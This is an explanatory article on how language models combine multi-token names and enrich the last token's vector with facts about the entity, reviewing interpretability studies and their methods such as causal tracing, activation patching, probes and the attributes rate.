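# Subject enrichment: how the early layers of language models turn a name into a representation of the entity

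## What is subject enrichment?

Subject enrichment is the process by which the early and middle layers of a language model add information about a named person, company or place to the vector at the last token of the name. A researcher can read many facts about the entity from that one vector partway through the network. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) described the process under this name in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. The topic belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the computations that a neural network performs.

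Researchers in this area usually treat a fact as having three parts. The subject is the entity (Beats Music), the relation is a property of that entity (its owner), and the attribute is the value of that property (Apple). A language model has to get from the name to "Apple" using the weights it learned by predicting the next piece of text, because it has no table of such triples.

### One prompt through the model

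Geva and colleagues used the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" as an example. They studied two models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. Both are decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and predict the next token at every position.

A token is a unit of text from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in these two models. Common words are often single tokens, while rarer names are split into several. For example, the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". For simplicity, we treat each word of the Beats Music prompt as one token.

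The model looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, which in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 is a list of 1,600 numbers. From then on every position has its own vector, and the layers (48 in GPT-2, 28 in GPT-J) change it by adding to it. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the rule at each position is:

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention part, and m(l) is the output of its MLP part. The starting point x(0) is the embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

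The two added terms do different jobs. Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head computes a set of weights over the positions available to it, takes a weighted mix of their vectors and adds a transformed version of that mix to the position it is updating. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

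m(l) = W₂ · σ(W₁ · (x(l−1) + a(l)))

In GPT-J the two parts run in parallel, so the MLP layer takes only x(l−1) as input. After the last layer, the output layer turns the vector at the final token, "by", into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the model has learned the fact, "Apple" gets the highest score.

Each layer only adds to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Researchers can therefore ask whether a given piece of information came from the embedding, the attention layers or the MLP layers. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later ones unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this to clear space, by adding the negative of what an earlier layer had added.

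### Why the last token of the name matters

In a decoder-only model, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, because a mask sets its attention weight on every later position to zero.

At "Beats", then, the model cannot tell whether the text is about a music service, a brand of headphones or a drummer. "Music" is the first position that can draw on the whole name, so it is the earliest place where the model could put the entity together. The mask does not force this to happen at "Music", because the positions for "is", "owned" and "by" can draw on the whole name too.

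By the same rule, the words "owned by" can't affect the vector at "Music", because they come after it. If the ending were "was founded in" instead, that vector would be identical at every layer. So if it contains information about the owner, the layers added that information without any input about which relation would follow. Alternatively, the model may do little more at the name than identify the entity, then look up the owner at a later position, where the relation is available.

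Other prompts put the relation first. In "The headquarter of WWE is in", also from Geva and colleagues, the word "headquarter" comes before the name, so attention can carry it to the name's position. The model could then look up only the attribute needed to complete the prompt. The mask permits this but doesn't require it, so experiments are needed to find out whether models do it.

### The three-step account

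Geva and colleagues proposed that a model recalls a fact in three steps. First, in enrichment, early layers, mainly MLP layers, add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. Next, information about the relation moves to the last position of the prompt, "by" in the example. Finally, in attribute extraction, attention heads at that position in the upper layers use the relation to pull the matching attribute out of the enriched vector. The evidence for enrichment came from experiments that switched layers off and from the attributes rate, a count of how many of the words most strongly associated with the vector belong to a word list for the entity. Geva and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so their account doesn't cover what happens when a model gets a fact wrong.

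### Causal tracing, where the idea came from

A year earlier, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) had already drawn attention to the name's last token. The paper introduced causal tracing, a method for finding which internal states carry a fact from the prompt to the answer. The method takes three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every internal vector.
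2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model loses some of the information about which landmark the prompt names, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved vector, at one position and one layer, and let the rest of the computation continue from there.

If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, the restored vector carried information that the model uses to produce the answer. Meng and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector recovered much of this loss if the vector was in one of two regions of the network. One region was in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model's answer is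 read from there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where restoring the vector at layer 15 alone recovered 8.7 points on average.

They then restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs and 1.6 for attention. In a further test, the researchers restored the vector at a low layer but froze the later MLP outputs at that position in their corrupted state. The restored vector lost its effect, which did not happen when they froze attention instead. A clean vector in the low layers therefore helps because later MLP layers process it. GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX gave similar results, although attention in the first layers at the last subject token played a more visible part in these models.

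From this, Meng and colleagues formed the localized factual association hypothesis. They proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a vector that encodes a subject and output properties of that subject memorised in training. These outputs accumulate, and attention in the higher layers copies the result to the last position. Geva and colleagues kept much of this account, but added a separate route for the relation, attributed part of the process to earlier MLP layers, and gave attention heads a larger role in picking out the answer. Their work was motivated by a puzzling 2023 finding by Peter Hase and colleagues that one can change a fact by editing weights away from where causal tracing locates it.

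Causal tracing alone cannot show whether a subject's vector has been enriched. Restoring a vector that already contained the Space Needle's city could bring back "Seattle", but so could restoring one that only identified the Space Needle, if later layers looked up the city. Distinguishing these cases requires examining what the vector contains.

### Four tools and their limits

Causal tracing is one version of activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an internal vector in one run of the model with the vector from another run and observes how the output changes. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of saving a vector while the model processes "The Louvre is in", inserting it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and checking whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris.

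Patching a clean vector into a corrupted run tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching a corrupted vector into a clean run tests whether the original was necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. If an answer needs two components together, for example, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but repairing only one doesn't restore it. Patching also traces only the difference between the two prompts, so swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre finds components that handle the landmark but misses those that would respond to any landmark in the same way. To find the components that select which attribute to recall, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest keeping the landmark fixed and comparing a prompt about its city with an otherwise identical prompt about its country.

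The choice of corruption also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that random noise of the kind used in causal tracing sometimes fails to corrupt the prompt, and that the model can still find the right answer at a noise level just below the original one. Meng and colleagues had reported that their results held up under different noise settings.

Ablation, or knockout, removes a component's output, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many texts. The researcher then measures how much the model's performance drops. A large drop shows that the model depended on the component for those inputs, but not what the component contributed, because ablation removes its whole output at once. The drop may also overstate the component's role, since setting the output to zero can put the network in a state that never arises in normal use. Using an average is somewhat less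 disruptive. A small drop may mean that the component matters little or that a backup component took over, as happens in some models. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. Geva and colleagues also used a narrower kind of knockout, which blocks attention between two chosen positions. Information can bypass such a block by moving in an earlier layer, so they blocked several consecutive layers at a time.

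Patching and ablation interfere with the computation. The other two tools leave it alone and try to read what a vector contains.

Vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to an intermediate vector and lists the tokens with the highest scores. In effect, these are the tokens the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. The method needs no training and gives its result in words, so it is a natural way to look for an entity's attributes in the vector at its name. A high score shows that the vector already points towards that word in the model's output space, but not how the word relates to the entity. "Apple" near the top of a list for Beats Music could reflect an owner, a competitor or a company that often appears in the same articles.

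A word's absence from the method's output is even weaker evidence. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the method gives poor results on several model families. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top word in more than half of the layers was often the input token. One reason is that layers far apart can represent the same feature differently, while the output layer fits only the last layer. Belrose and colleagues corrected for this by training a small translation step for each layer. Geva and colleagues used the uncorrected version, which they call an approximation that is weakest in early layers. This is a problem because subject enrichment is a theory about early layers.

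A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property, such as which sport an athlete plays, from a model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds on names outside its training set, the property is linearly decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the vector's entries can recover it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a probe can fail even when the model holds the information, because recovering it may require a nonlinear decoder. A probe may also score well by memorising which words go with which labels. To check for this, researchers give words random labels and measure how well the probe learns them.

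Even when a probe really does decode information from a model, that doesn't show that the model uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this with a probe for true and false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing internal features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's behaviour flipped the model's output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

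## How does a name split into several tokens become one representation?

None of the tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" refers to Pietro Mennea on its own, so a model has to combine them into one representation of him before it can add facts about him. Researchers call this step detokenization. It happens at the same position as subject enrichment and in overlapping layers, so an experiment that disturbs one can easily disturb the other.

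The term "detokenization" goes back to Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 described neurons in early layers that respond to the last token of a multi-token word, a compound word or a famous person's name. They also found neurons near the output that do the reverse, where a neuron might respond to "st" and raise the score of "rag", which helps the model write "straggler". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) recounts this work and a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who found neurons in the open Pythia models that respond to combinations such as "Bloom" followed by "ington", or "apple developer". Each of these neurons responds to several unrelated combinations, so it can't identify a name by itself. Both studies gave examples of detokenization but left open how often it succeeds and which components carry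 it out.

### Reading the whole word from its last token

If a model combines a word's tokens at the last one, the whole word should be recoverable from that position. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested this in Llama 2 7B and three other open models. They ran the model on multi-token words from Wikipedia, each with the 100 tokens that preceded it, and saved the vector at the word's last token after every layer. They then replaced X with one saved vector in a new prompt, "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". The new prompt contains none of the word's tokens, so the model can identify the word only from the inserted vector.

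In Llama 2 7B, vectors from layers 5 to 7 worked best, and the model wrote out the correct word 64% of the time. Across their tests, Kaplan and colleagues found that three to five layers were usually enough, though some words needed up to 15. For 22.6% of the multi-token words, the model could not repeat the word from any layer's vector. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's "inner lexicon" may lack these words. The method could also cause some of these failures, because it feeds a vector from the middle of the network into the first layer, which normally receives only embeddings.

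A second test used words that have a token of their own. The researchers split each word, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the vector at the last piece came to resemble the embedding of the whole word more than that of any other token. In Llama 2 7B it did so for more than 80% of words at about layer 15, and for 93.2% in at least one layer. When they introduced typos instead, the figure peaked at about 40%. The layer at which a word appears complete depends partly on how it is measured. The peak comes much later here than in the repetition test, probably because in that test the model can process the inserted vector through all its layers before answering, whereas here the vector itself must already resemble the word's embedding.

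The last token's vector might also just reflect that the word's tokens often occur together. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues compared 10,000 real words with nonwords made by shuffling the same tokens, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier based on the most similar vectors told the two groups apart with 89% accuracy at layer 13. At the second-to-last token it reached only 61%, even though the tokens up to that point also occur together in real words, so the distinction seems to depend on the word being complete.

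### What happens to the individual tokens

While the whole word becomes readable at its last token, the tokens that make it up become harder to read there. For each layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, Feucht and colleagues trained separate linear probes to predict the current token or a neighbouring one from a single vector. They tested the probes on names from Meng and colleagues' dataset of factual prompts, using only prompts the models answered correctly.

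At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy at identifying the current and previous tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the probes would become much less accurate at identifying both "Star" and "Wars". The drop also appeared at the last tokens of ordinary multi-token words, but not at the first or middle tokens of names. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure, and interpret it as a trace of the process that turns groups of tokens into units of meaning. They also considered whether the probes had seen too few names in training, but names were about as common in the training data as the other sequences, and a shortage would have lowered accuracy on first and middle tokens too.

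If erasure marks the end of a unit, it should be possible to find a model's units by looking for it. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, Feucht and colleagues defined an erasure score:

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ s(t, i) · δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

The sum runs over every position t in the sequence and over i = −1 and i = −2, which are one and two tokens back. The probe at position t predicts the token at position t + i, and δ(t, i) is how much the probability it gives the correct token falls between layers 1 and 9. The sign s is +1 if that token is inside the sequence and −1 if it is outside. A sequence therefore scores highly when information about its own tokens fades but information about the text before it does not. For example, Llama 2 splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". The incomplete sequence "g", "ary" scores lower if information about "Cal" fades too.

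In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method recovered about 1,800 sequences from Llama 2, including "North Dakota" and "Czech Republic", and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names. The share was 5% for Llama 3, which has a vocabulary four times as large. In both models, the method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words and names in the articles. Erasure is therefore clear on average but a poor way to detect individual words and names. Feucht and colleagues also restricted their analysis to entities that the models know, so it's unclear whether erasure also happens for invented towns or obscure people.

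### How attention gathers the tokens

Only attention can bring information about "Star" to the position of "Wars". Kaplan and colleagues took 5,571 two-token words and measured how strongly the second token attends to the first in Llama 2 7B. The attention weight was high in the first two or three layers, then fell by up to about 90%. Single-token words attended much less to the preceding token at first, but more in later layers. This suggests that the model combines a word's tokens in early layers and then mostly stops attending to the earlier ones.

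Part of this preference is visible in a model's weights without running the model at all. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. At this point each vector is just a token embedding plus a position embedding, so they could break the attention score into separate terms. One term depends on the two tokens:

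T(i, j) = e(i) · W · e(j)ᵀ / (σ(i) · σ(j))

Here e(i) and e(j) are the embeddings of the current and earlier tokens, W combines the weights that a head uses to compare positions, and the two σ values come from normalisation. The researchers fixed the current token and calculated this term with each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary as the earlier token. In head 7, the highest-scoring token for "Jackson" was "Peter", followed by "Jesse" and "Michael". For "iens" it was "sap", which gives "sapiens".

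To see whether such examples were typical, Kamoda and colleagues compared the scores with how often pairs of tokens occur together in a large web corpus, using AUROC, a measure of ranking quality on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 averaged 0.88, while several other heads scored below 0.5. Other terms depend on position and increase attention to nearby tokens. Together, these terms direct the head towards nearby tokens that often form a unit with the current one.

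The weights show which tokens the first layer tends to combine, but not what information the combination contains. A high score for "Michael" and "Jackson" reflects that the two often appear together, which requires no information about a singer. Kamoda and colleagues also note that their analysis doesn't explain how the model avoids combining tokens when the current word is already complete.

### Separating attention from the MLP layers

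*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens next. The researchers used activation patching to separate the contribution of attention from that of the MLP layers. Their main experiments used Llama 2 7B and 8,933 English words that its tokenizer can represent as a single token. Each word can also enter the model as two tokens, so they could compare the representation the model builds from the two pieces with its representation of the intact word.

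They call their measure of success canonicity:

canonicity = cos(h_split, h_whole)

Here h_split is the vector at the last token of the split word, h_whole is the vector for the same word as a single token, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Busigin and Pinter took both vectors at layer 30 of 32, counting from zero. In the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity, the model's top next-token prediction was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" plus "vanced" works well, but after "advance" plus "d" the model predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word.

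The researchers then built pairs of words in which one split succeeds and the other fails. In some pairs, the words share their last token. "Po" plus "or" gives a good representation of "poor" (canonicity 0.91), while "err" plus "or" gives a bad one of "error" (0.48). The MLP layer at the last position starts from the same embedding for both words, so the difference must come from what attention brings from the first token. In other pairs, the words share their first token, as with "folder" (0.94) and "food" (0.51), which both start with "fo". Here attention draws on the same first token, so the difference must come from how the model processes the second.

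In each pair, Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed one. They measured how far the failed run moved towards the successful word:

gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

All three values are similarities to the intact version of the successful word. Before patching, the average similarity was about 0.43 for failed runs and 0.95 for successful ones.

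When the names shared their last token, patching the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. When they shared their first token instead, the same patch closed only 1%, while patching the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention first carries a signal from the earlier token to the last position, and the MLP layer then combines it with the token already there.

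Attention also moves information between ordinary neighbouring words, so the researchers repeated the first intervention on pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". It closed 6.2% of the gap for these pairs, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same adapted measure. The main patches also changed the model's predictions. Patching attention raised agreement with the intact word's top prediction from 3.5% to 27.6%, and patching the MLP output raised it from 1.9% to 26.8%.

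Three of the layer's attention heads carry most of the signal. Head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and heads 24 and 28 together closed another 7%, but patching all three at once closed 39%, more than the sum of their separate effects. Their outputs point only very slightly towards the embedding of the intact word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. Attention apparently delivers a weak signal specific to the first token rather than a finished word, and the MLP layer needs that signal to build the rest.

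### Does the MLP layer look the word up?

Kaplan and colleagues described the MLP layers as retrieving words from an inner lexicon. When they compared MLP outputs with whole-word embeddings, the correct word appeared in the MLP outputs a few layers before it appeared in the residual stream. They then removed the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. After this, they could recover 18% of split words, such as "eat" plus "ing", at the last token, down from 85%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little effect.

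They also tested whether this matters for recalling facts. With each country's name split into two tokens, Llama 2 7B named the capitals of 88% of countries. Removing random MLP outputs lowered this to 74%, while removing those that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. A model can therefore fail to recall a fact because it hasn't assembled the name properly, even if the fact is intact elsewhere. This complicates experiments that switch off early MLP layers at a name and treat the resulting loss as evidence that those layers supply the entity's attributes.

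Busigin and Pinter dispute discrete key-value retrieval, in which a recognised combination of tokens triggers a stored entry. They multiplied the MLP output of layer 1 by factors between 0 and 4. At the last token, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 with the output removed to 0.95 at its normal strength, then declined as they amplified the output further. They found no threshold at which the word suddenly appeared, and argue that this rules out discrete retrieval.

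That conclusion seems too strong. They scaled the MLP layer's output, which comes after any lookup inside it. Even if the layer had retrieved a fixed vector for "poor", adding 20%, 50% or 80% of that vector could move the residual stream gradually towards the word. The result does suggest that later layers can respond before the signal crosses a threshold. Testing for a lookup within the layer would require varying the layer's input and checking whether its output changes abruptly.

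The two accounts also disagree less than they seem to. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because it builds a word from several vectors rather than from a key-value dictionary, and because the same word may be available in more than one layer. In both accounts, attention gathers the tokens and MLP layers turn them into a word. They differ over whether "retrieval" describes the second step well.

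### Longer words and other models

Busigin and Pinter found that in words split into more than two tokens, information travels to the last token in stages. In Llama 2 7B, the residual stream at the last token held enough information to close 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words, layer 5 for three-token words and layer 6 for six-token words. Each intermediate token passes information along within a window of two or three layers, which starts about one layer later for each position. Corrupting all the intermediate tokens at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. This loss was larger than the sum of the losses from corrupting them one at a time, which suggests that the intermediate tokens can partly replace each other.

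The same two steps appeared in all twelve models tested, which have between 410 million and 7.1 billion parameters. The number of layers these steps took varied a lot with how each model encodes token order. Models with rotary encoding, in which attention depends on the distance between tokens, needed the fewest layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed more. BLOOM, which uses ALiBi to reduce attention scores in proportion to distance, fell in between for short words. The table gives the first layer at which the last token's vector closed at least 80% of the gap.

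| Position encoding | Models | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 2B, three Pythia models | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM 7B | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-2 Large and XL, GPT-Neo 1.3B, two OPT models | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Busigin and Pinter suspect that rotary models can find the preceding token in one step, while the others must first compute which position is adjacent. They haven't tested this explanation, and the twelve models differ in other ways, although none of those differences divides them into the same two groups.

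In GPT-2 XL, four-token words reach the 80% mark only at layer 17. Earlier causal tracing in the same model found a strong effect at the last subject token around layer 15. If the model processes long names like long words, it may still be assembling some of them in the layers where Meng and colleagues proposed that it recalls their properties.

Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that they don't know whether their mechanism applies to names that the tokenizer always splits, and the question is still open. Their method compares each split word with its intact single-token version, so it excludes these names. "Pietro Mennea" is one of them, and so are the names of most people and places in studies of factual recall. The model has also seen "poor" as a single token many times in training, so it may be mapping the unusual split to a representation it already has. A name that is always split has no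 single-token representation to map to. Busigin and Pinter also say that a vector with low canonicity could still represent the word in a different form that later layers can use.

### Regenerating names from a single vector

In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) studied real names, though they examined the resulting representation without isolating each step that produces it. They took the vector at the last token of a name and inserted it at the start of a fresh run. Keeping the model's weights fixed, they trained one additional vector per layer to make the model write out the name. The names came from a standard dataset for detecting names in text, in which 87% have at least two tokens. They counted a result as correct only if it matched the name exactly.

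The best models, including Phi-2 and Pythia 6.9B, regenerated up to 65% of names from this one vector, with the best results in middle layers. As a control, Morand and colleagues trained the same method on random three-token sequences that ended at the end of a word, and Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of them. However, Phi-2 regenerated 33% of names from the embedding of the last token alone, before any layer had combined information from the tokens. Some names consist of a single token, and the model can presumably guess others from their ending. Roughly half of the successes may therefore not depend on detokenization.

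The researchers also gave the model the sentence in which the name had appeared. Phi-2 then reproduced 93% of names, because it could find the right one in the text and copy it. Random sequences reached at most 19%, even though the sentence contained the answer, so missing information alone can't explain their low score without context. The model seems to have difficulty processing an arbitrary run of three tokens as a unit.

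A name's frequency in a large training corpus mattered more for regeneration than its number of tokens, although the two are related. The last token's vector was usually enough for common names, whatever their length, but for rare names it often wasn't, and the model had to rely on the context. Morand and colleagues see this as a challenge to the assumption that the last token captures the whole entity. Their measure is strict, however, because a vector may identify a person well enough for the model to recall facts about them without determining the exact spelling of their name.

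They also removed the output of one attention or MLP block at a time in Phi-2, to find the layer where a name's representation is completed. Only removals in the first layer had much effect on the final vector. They concluded that the representation builds up gradually, with a lot of redundancy between layers. This is compatible with the large effects that Busigin and Pinter found in the earliest layers, but gives less support to the idea that the model identifies the name in a single later layer.

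### How can a model spell a name after its tokens fade?

These results may be compatible with token erasure, because the two studies read the vector differently. Feucht and colleagues used linear probes, and found that information about tokens like "Star" and "Wars" fades. Morand and colleagues passed the vector through the entire model, which could still write "Star Wars" from it.

One possibility is that the tokens remain in a form that a linear probe can't decode. Another is that the vector identifies the entity and the model writes the entity's name from memory, much as the late neurons described by Elhage's team help write out a word one token at a time. The second explanation fits the importance of frequency, since a model is more likely to have learned the spelling of a common name. It also fits some errors, such as Phi-2 writing "Yangon" for "Rangoon", another name for the same city,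 and "Carlo Mazzone" for "Roberto Mancini", another Italian football manager.

Other errors point to the first explanation. "IGLS" became "GLIS" and "Lahd" became "Hlad", which suggests that the model had some of the letters or tokens but not their order. "David Boon" became "J. Boon", which keeps only the surname. Models probably use both the entity's identity and leftover tokens, relying more on identity for well-known entities and more on tokens for obscure ones. Feucht and colleagues studied Llama models, while Morand and colleagues studied Pythia and Phi, so a direct test would have to measure erasure and regeneration on the same names in the same model.

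A vector that is better for regenerating a name can be worse for retrieving facts about the entity. Morand and colleagues found that Phi-2 could regenerate a name more easily from the average of all its tokens' vectors than from the last token's vector alone. But when they trained a linear map from a landmark's vector to its country, the averaged vectors did worse than the last token's.

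## How much about an entity can be read at its name, and which layers put it there?

At the last token of "Iron Man", a model's vector may represent the two words as the name of one character. It may or may not also contain information about Marvel, armour or Tony Stark. To find out, Geva and colleagues measured at each layer how much of the vector's content relates to the entity, using a metric called the attributes rate.

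### How the attributes rate works

The attributes rate compares two sets of tokens, one from the model and one from Wikipedia. For the first set, T, the researchers take the vector at the last token of the name at a given layer, project it onto the vocabulary and keep the 50 tokens with the highest scores. The second set, A(s), holds words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject s. The rate is the share of the model's tokens that also appear in the Wikipedia set:

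attributes rate = |T ∩ A(s)| / |T|

If 20 of the 50 tokens are in the Wikipedia set, the rate is 40%. Geva and colleagues preferred an automatic measure because human raters often disagree about how closely two words are related.

To build the Wikipedia set, the researchers retrieved 100 paragraphs for each subject by searching for its name with BM25, a standard algorithm that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. They kept a paragraph only if the exact name appeared in its text or in the title of its page or section, since a search for the 2020 Summer Olympics could otherwise bring in paragraphs about the 2004 Games. This left 50 to 60 paragraphs per subject on average. They then split these into tokens with the model's tokenizer and removed duplicates, tokens of fewer than three characters, and very common words such as "the".

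The final sets were large, averaging 1,154 tokens for GPT-2 XL and 1,073 for GPT-J. Even so, 50 tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary would score only about 2%.

### An illustration with "Iron Man"

Geva and colleagues report that the top tokens for "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL include 3, 2, Marvel, Ultron, Avenger, comics, suit, armor, Tony, Mark, Stark and 2020. Suppose for illustration that the Wikipedia set contains the nine words but none of the three numbers. The rate for these 12 tokens would then be 9/12, or 75%. The true rate for Iron Man could be quite different, because it is calculated from 50 tokens and the published ones are only examples.

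The example also shows how the measure can go wrong. "2" and "3" probably come from the film sequels, but they can never count because they are too short. "Mark" would count whether it refers to the numbered versions of Stark's suit or is just a common first name that also appears in a cast list.

### From the embedding to the upper layers

Geva and colleagues calculated the rate for prompts that the models answered correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. In both models, the rate at the last token of the name rose through the layers and came close to 50%.

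They also calculated this rate at the first token of the name, at the token just after the name and at the end of the prompt. In the middle and upper layers, it was much lower at all three. The low rate just after the name is the most informative, because attention at that position can also reach the whole name. The model seems to gather related words at the end of the name, rather than at every position that can attend to the name.

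Some of these words could have been there before any layer ran. For example, the embedding of "Microsoft" might already point towards "Windows". Geva and colleagues therefore applied the same measure to the embeddings of the name's tokens, both individually and averaged.

| What the researchers projected | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the name's token embeddings | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Best single token embedding in the name | 19.3% | 28.6% |
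| Vector at the last token, upper layers | close to 50% | close to 50% |

The second row is a generous baseline because it uses the highest-scoring token in each name. The layers clearly add a lot beyond it. But in GPT-J the best single embedding already gets more than halfway to the final figure, so some of the words that count in the upper layers may be associated with a single word in the name rather than with the entity. The name's own words could also raise the rate. Every paragraph the researchers kept is linked to the exact name, usually because the name appears in it, and none of the filters they describe removes the name's tokens from the set.

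### Switching off MLP and attention layers

If the embeddings don't supply most of the related words, the attention or MLP layers must. Geva and colleagues tested each type by setting its output to zero at the last token of the name, for ten consecutive layers at a time. They then measured the attributes rate at a later layer where it is normally high (layer 40 of 48 in GPT-2 XL and layer 22 of 28 in GPT-J).

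In GPT-2 XL, removing early MLP layers lowered the rate by about 88% on average. If the rate started near 50%, that would leave about 6%, little more than the score for the average of the name's embeddings. Removing attention layers lowered the rate by less than 30%. The researchers found a similar pattern in GPT-J and when they read the vector at other layers of GPT-2 XL. They concluded that early MLP layers are the main source of enrichment.

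The small effect of attention is surprising, because attention is the only way for information about "Iron" to reach the position of "Man". If the first ten attention layers add nothing there, the model can't combine the two words in those layers. One explanation is that attention in later layers brings in information from the missing tokens once the block ends. Another is that the measure doesn't require the model to identify the entity precisely. A vector that represents only a surname or the second half of a company's name may still point towards many words in a set of more than a thousand.

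### Does the answer depend on the enriched vector?

A vector could contain many related words that the model never uses. Geva and colleagues first tested whether the model uses the information at the name by blocking attention from the last position of the prompt to the name. Blocking it in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. The attributes rate at the name is also high in these layers.

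Part of that drop came from blocking the first position in the text, where many of the prompts put the subject. GPT-style models depend heavily on that position, whatever token is there. When the researchers left it unblocked, the drop was at most 40%. They also tried blocking every token of the name except one. In GPT-2 XL, the probability typically fell by 50% to 100% if the last token was blocked, and usually stayed about the same if the last token was the one left unblocked.

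A second experiment tested whether the model needs the later, enriched version of the name. To detect when attention retrieves the answer, Geva and colleagues projected each layer's attention output at the end of the prompt onto the vocabulary. They recorded an extraction event whenever the top token was the model's eventual answer. At least one event occurred for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J.

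They then saved the vectors at the name from an early stage (the embeddings, or layer 1, 5, 10 or 20) and used them as the input to attention in all later layers, so attention had no access to what those layers added to the name. This reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%. Replacing the vectors of the other words with early versions had less effect, which suggests that the model finishes processing the relation much sooner than the name.

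The first layer made a large difference at every position, though. When the words outside the name were held at their embeddings, the extraction rate was only 5%, compared with 59% when they were held at the output of the first layer. The drop in extraction with an early vector at the name shows that the model uses later processing there, but not that it specifically needs the entity's attributes. An early vector lacks many of those attributes, but the model may also not have finished assembling the name by that point.

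Geva and colleagues also checked whether attention merely copies an answer that is already at the top of the subject vector's projection. Across extraction events, the answer's average rank in that projection was 999.5, so attention has to pick it out from among many candidates. They found that some attention heads contain subject–attribute pairs in their own weights.

This result also means that a high attributes rate doesn't show whether a vector contains the correct answer. The answer's average rank of about 1,000 is high in a vocabulary of 50,000, but it is far outside the top 50 tokens used to calculate the rate. A few very poor ranks may have skewed the average, so the typical answer could be closer to the top. Even so, the top 50 will often not include it.

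### Related words are not the same as known facts

Another published example is Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for his name include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The measure would count all four if they occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs that mention him, for example in an account of a state visit, so it cannot distinguish the country he led from one he may have visited.

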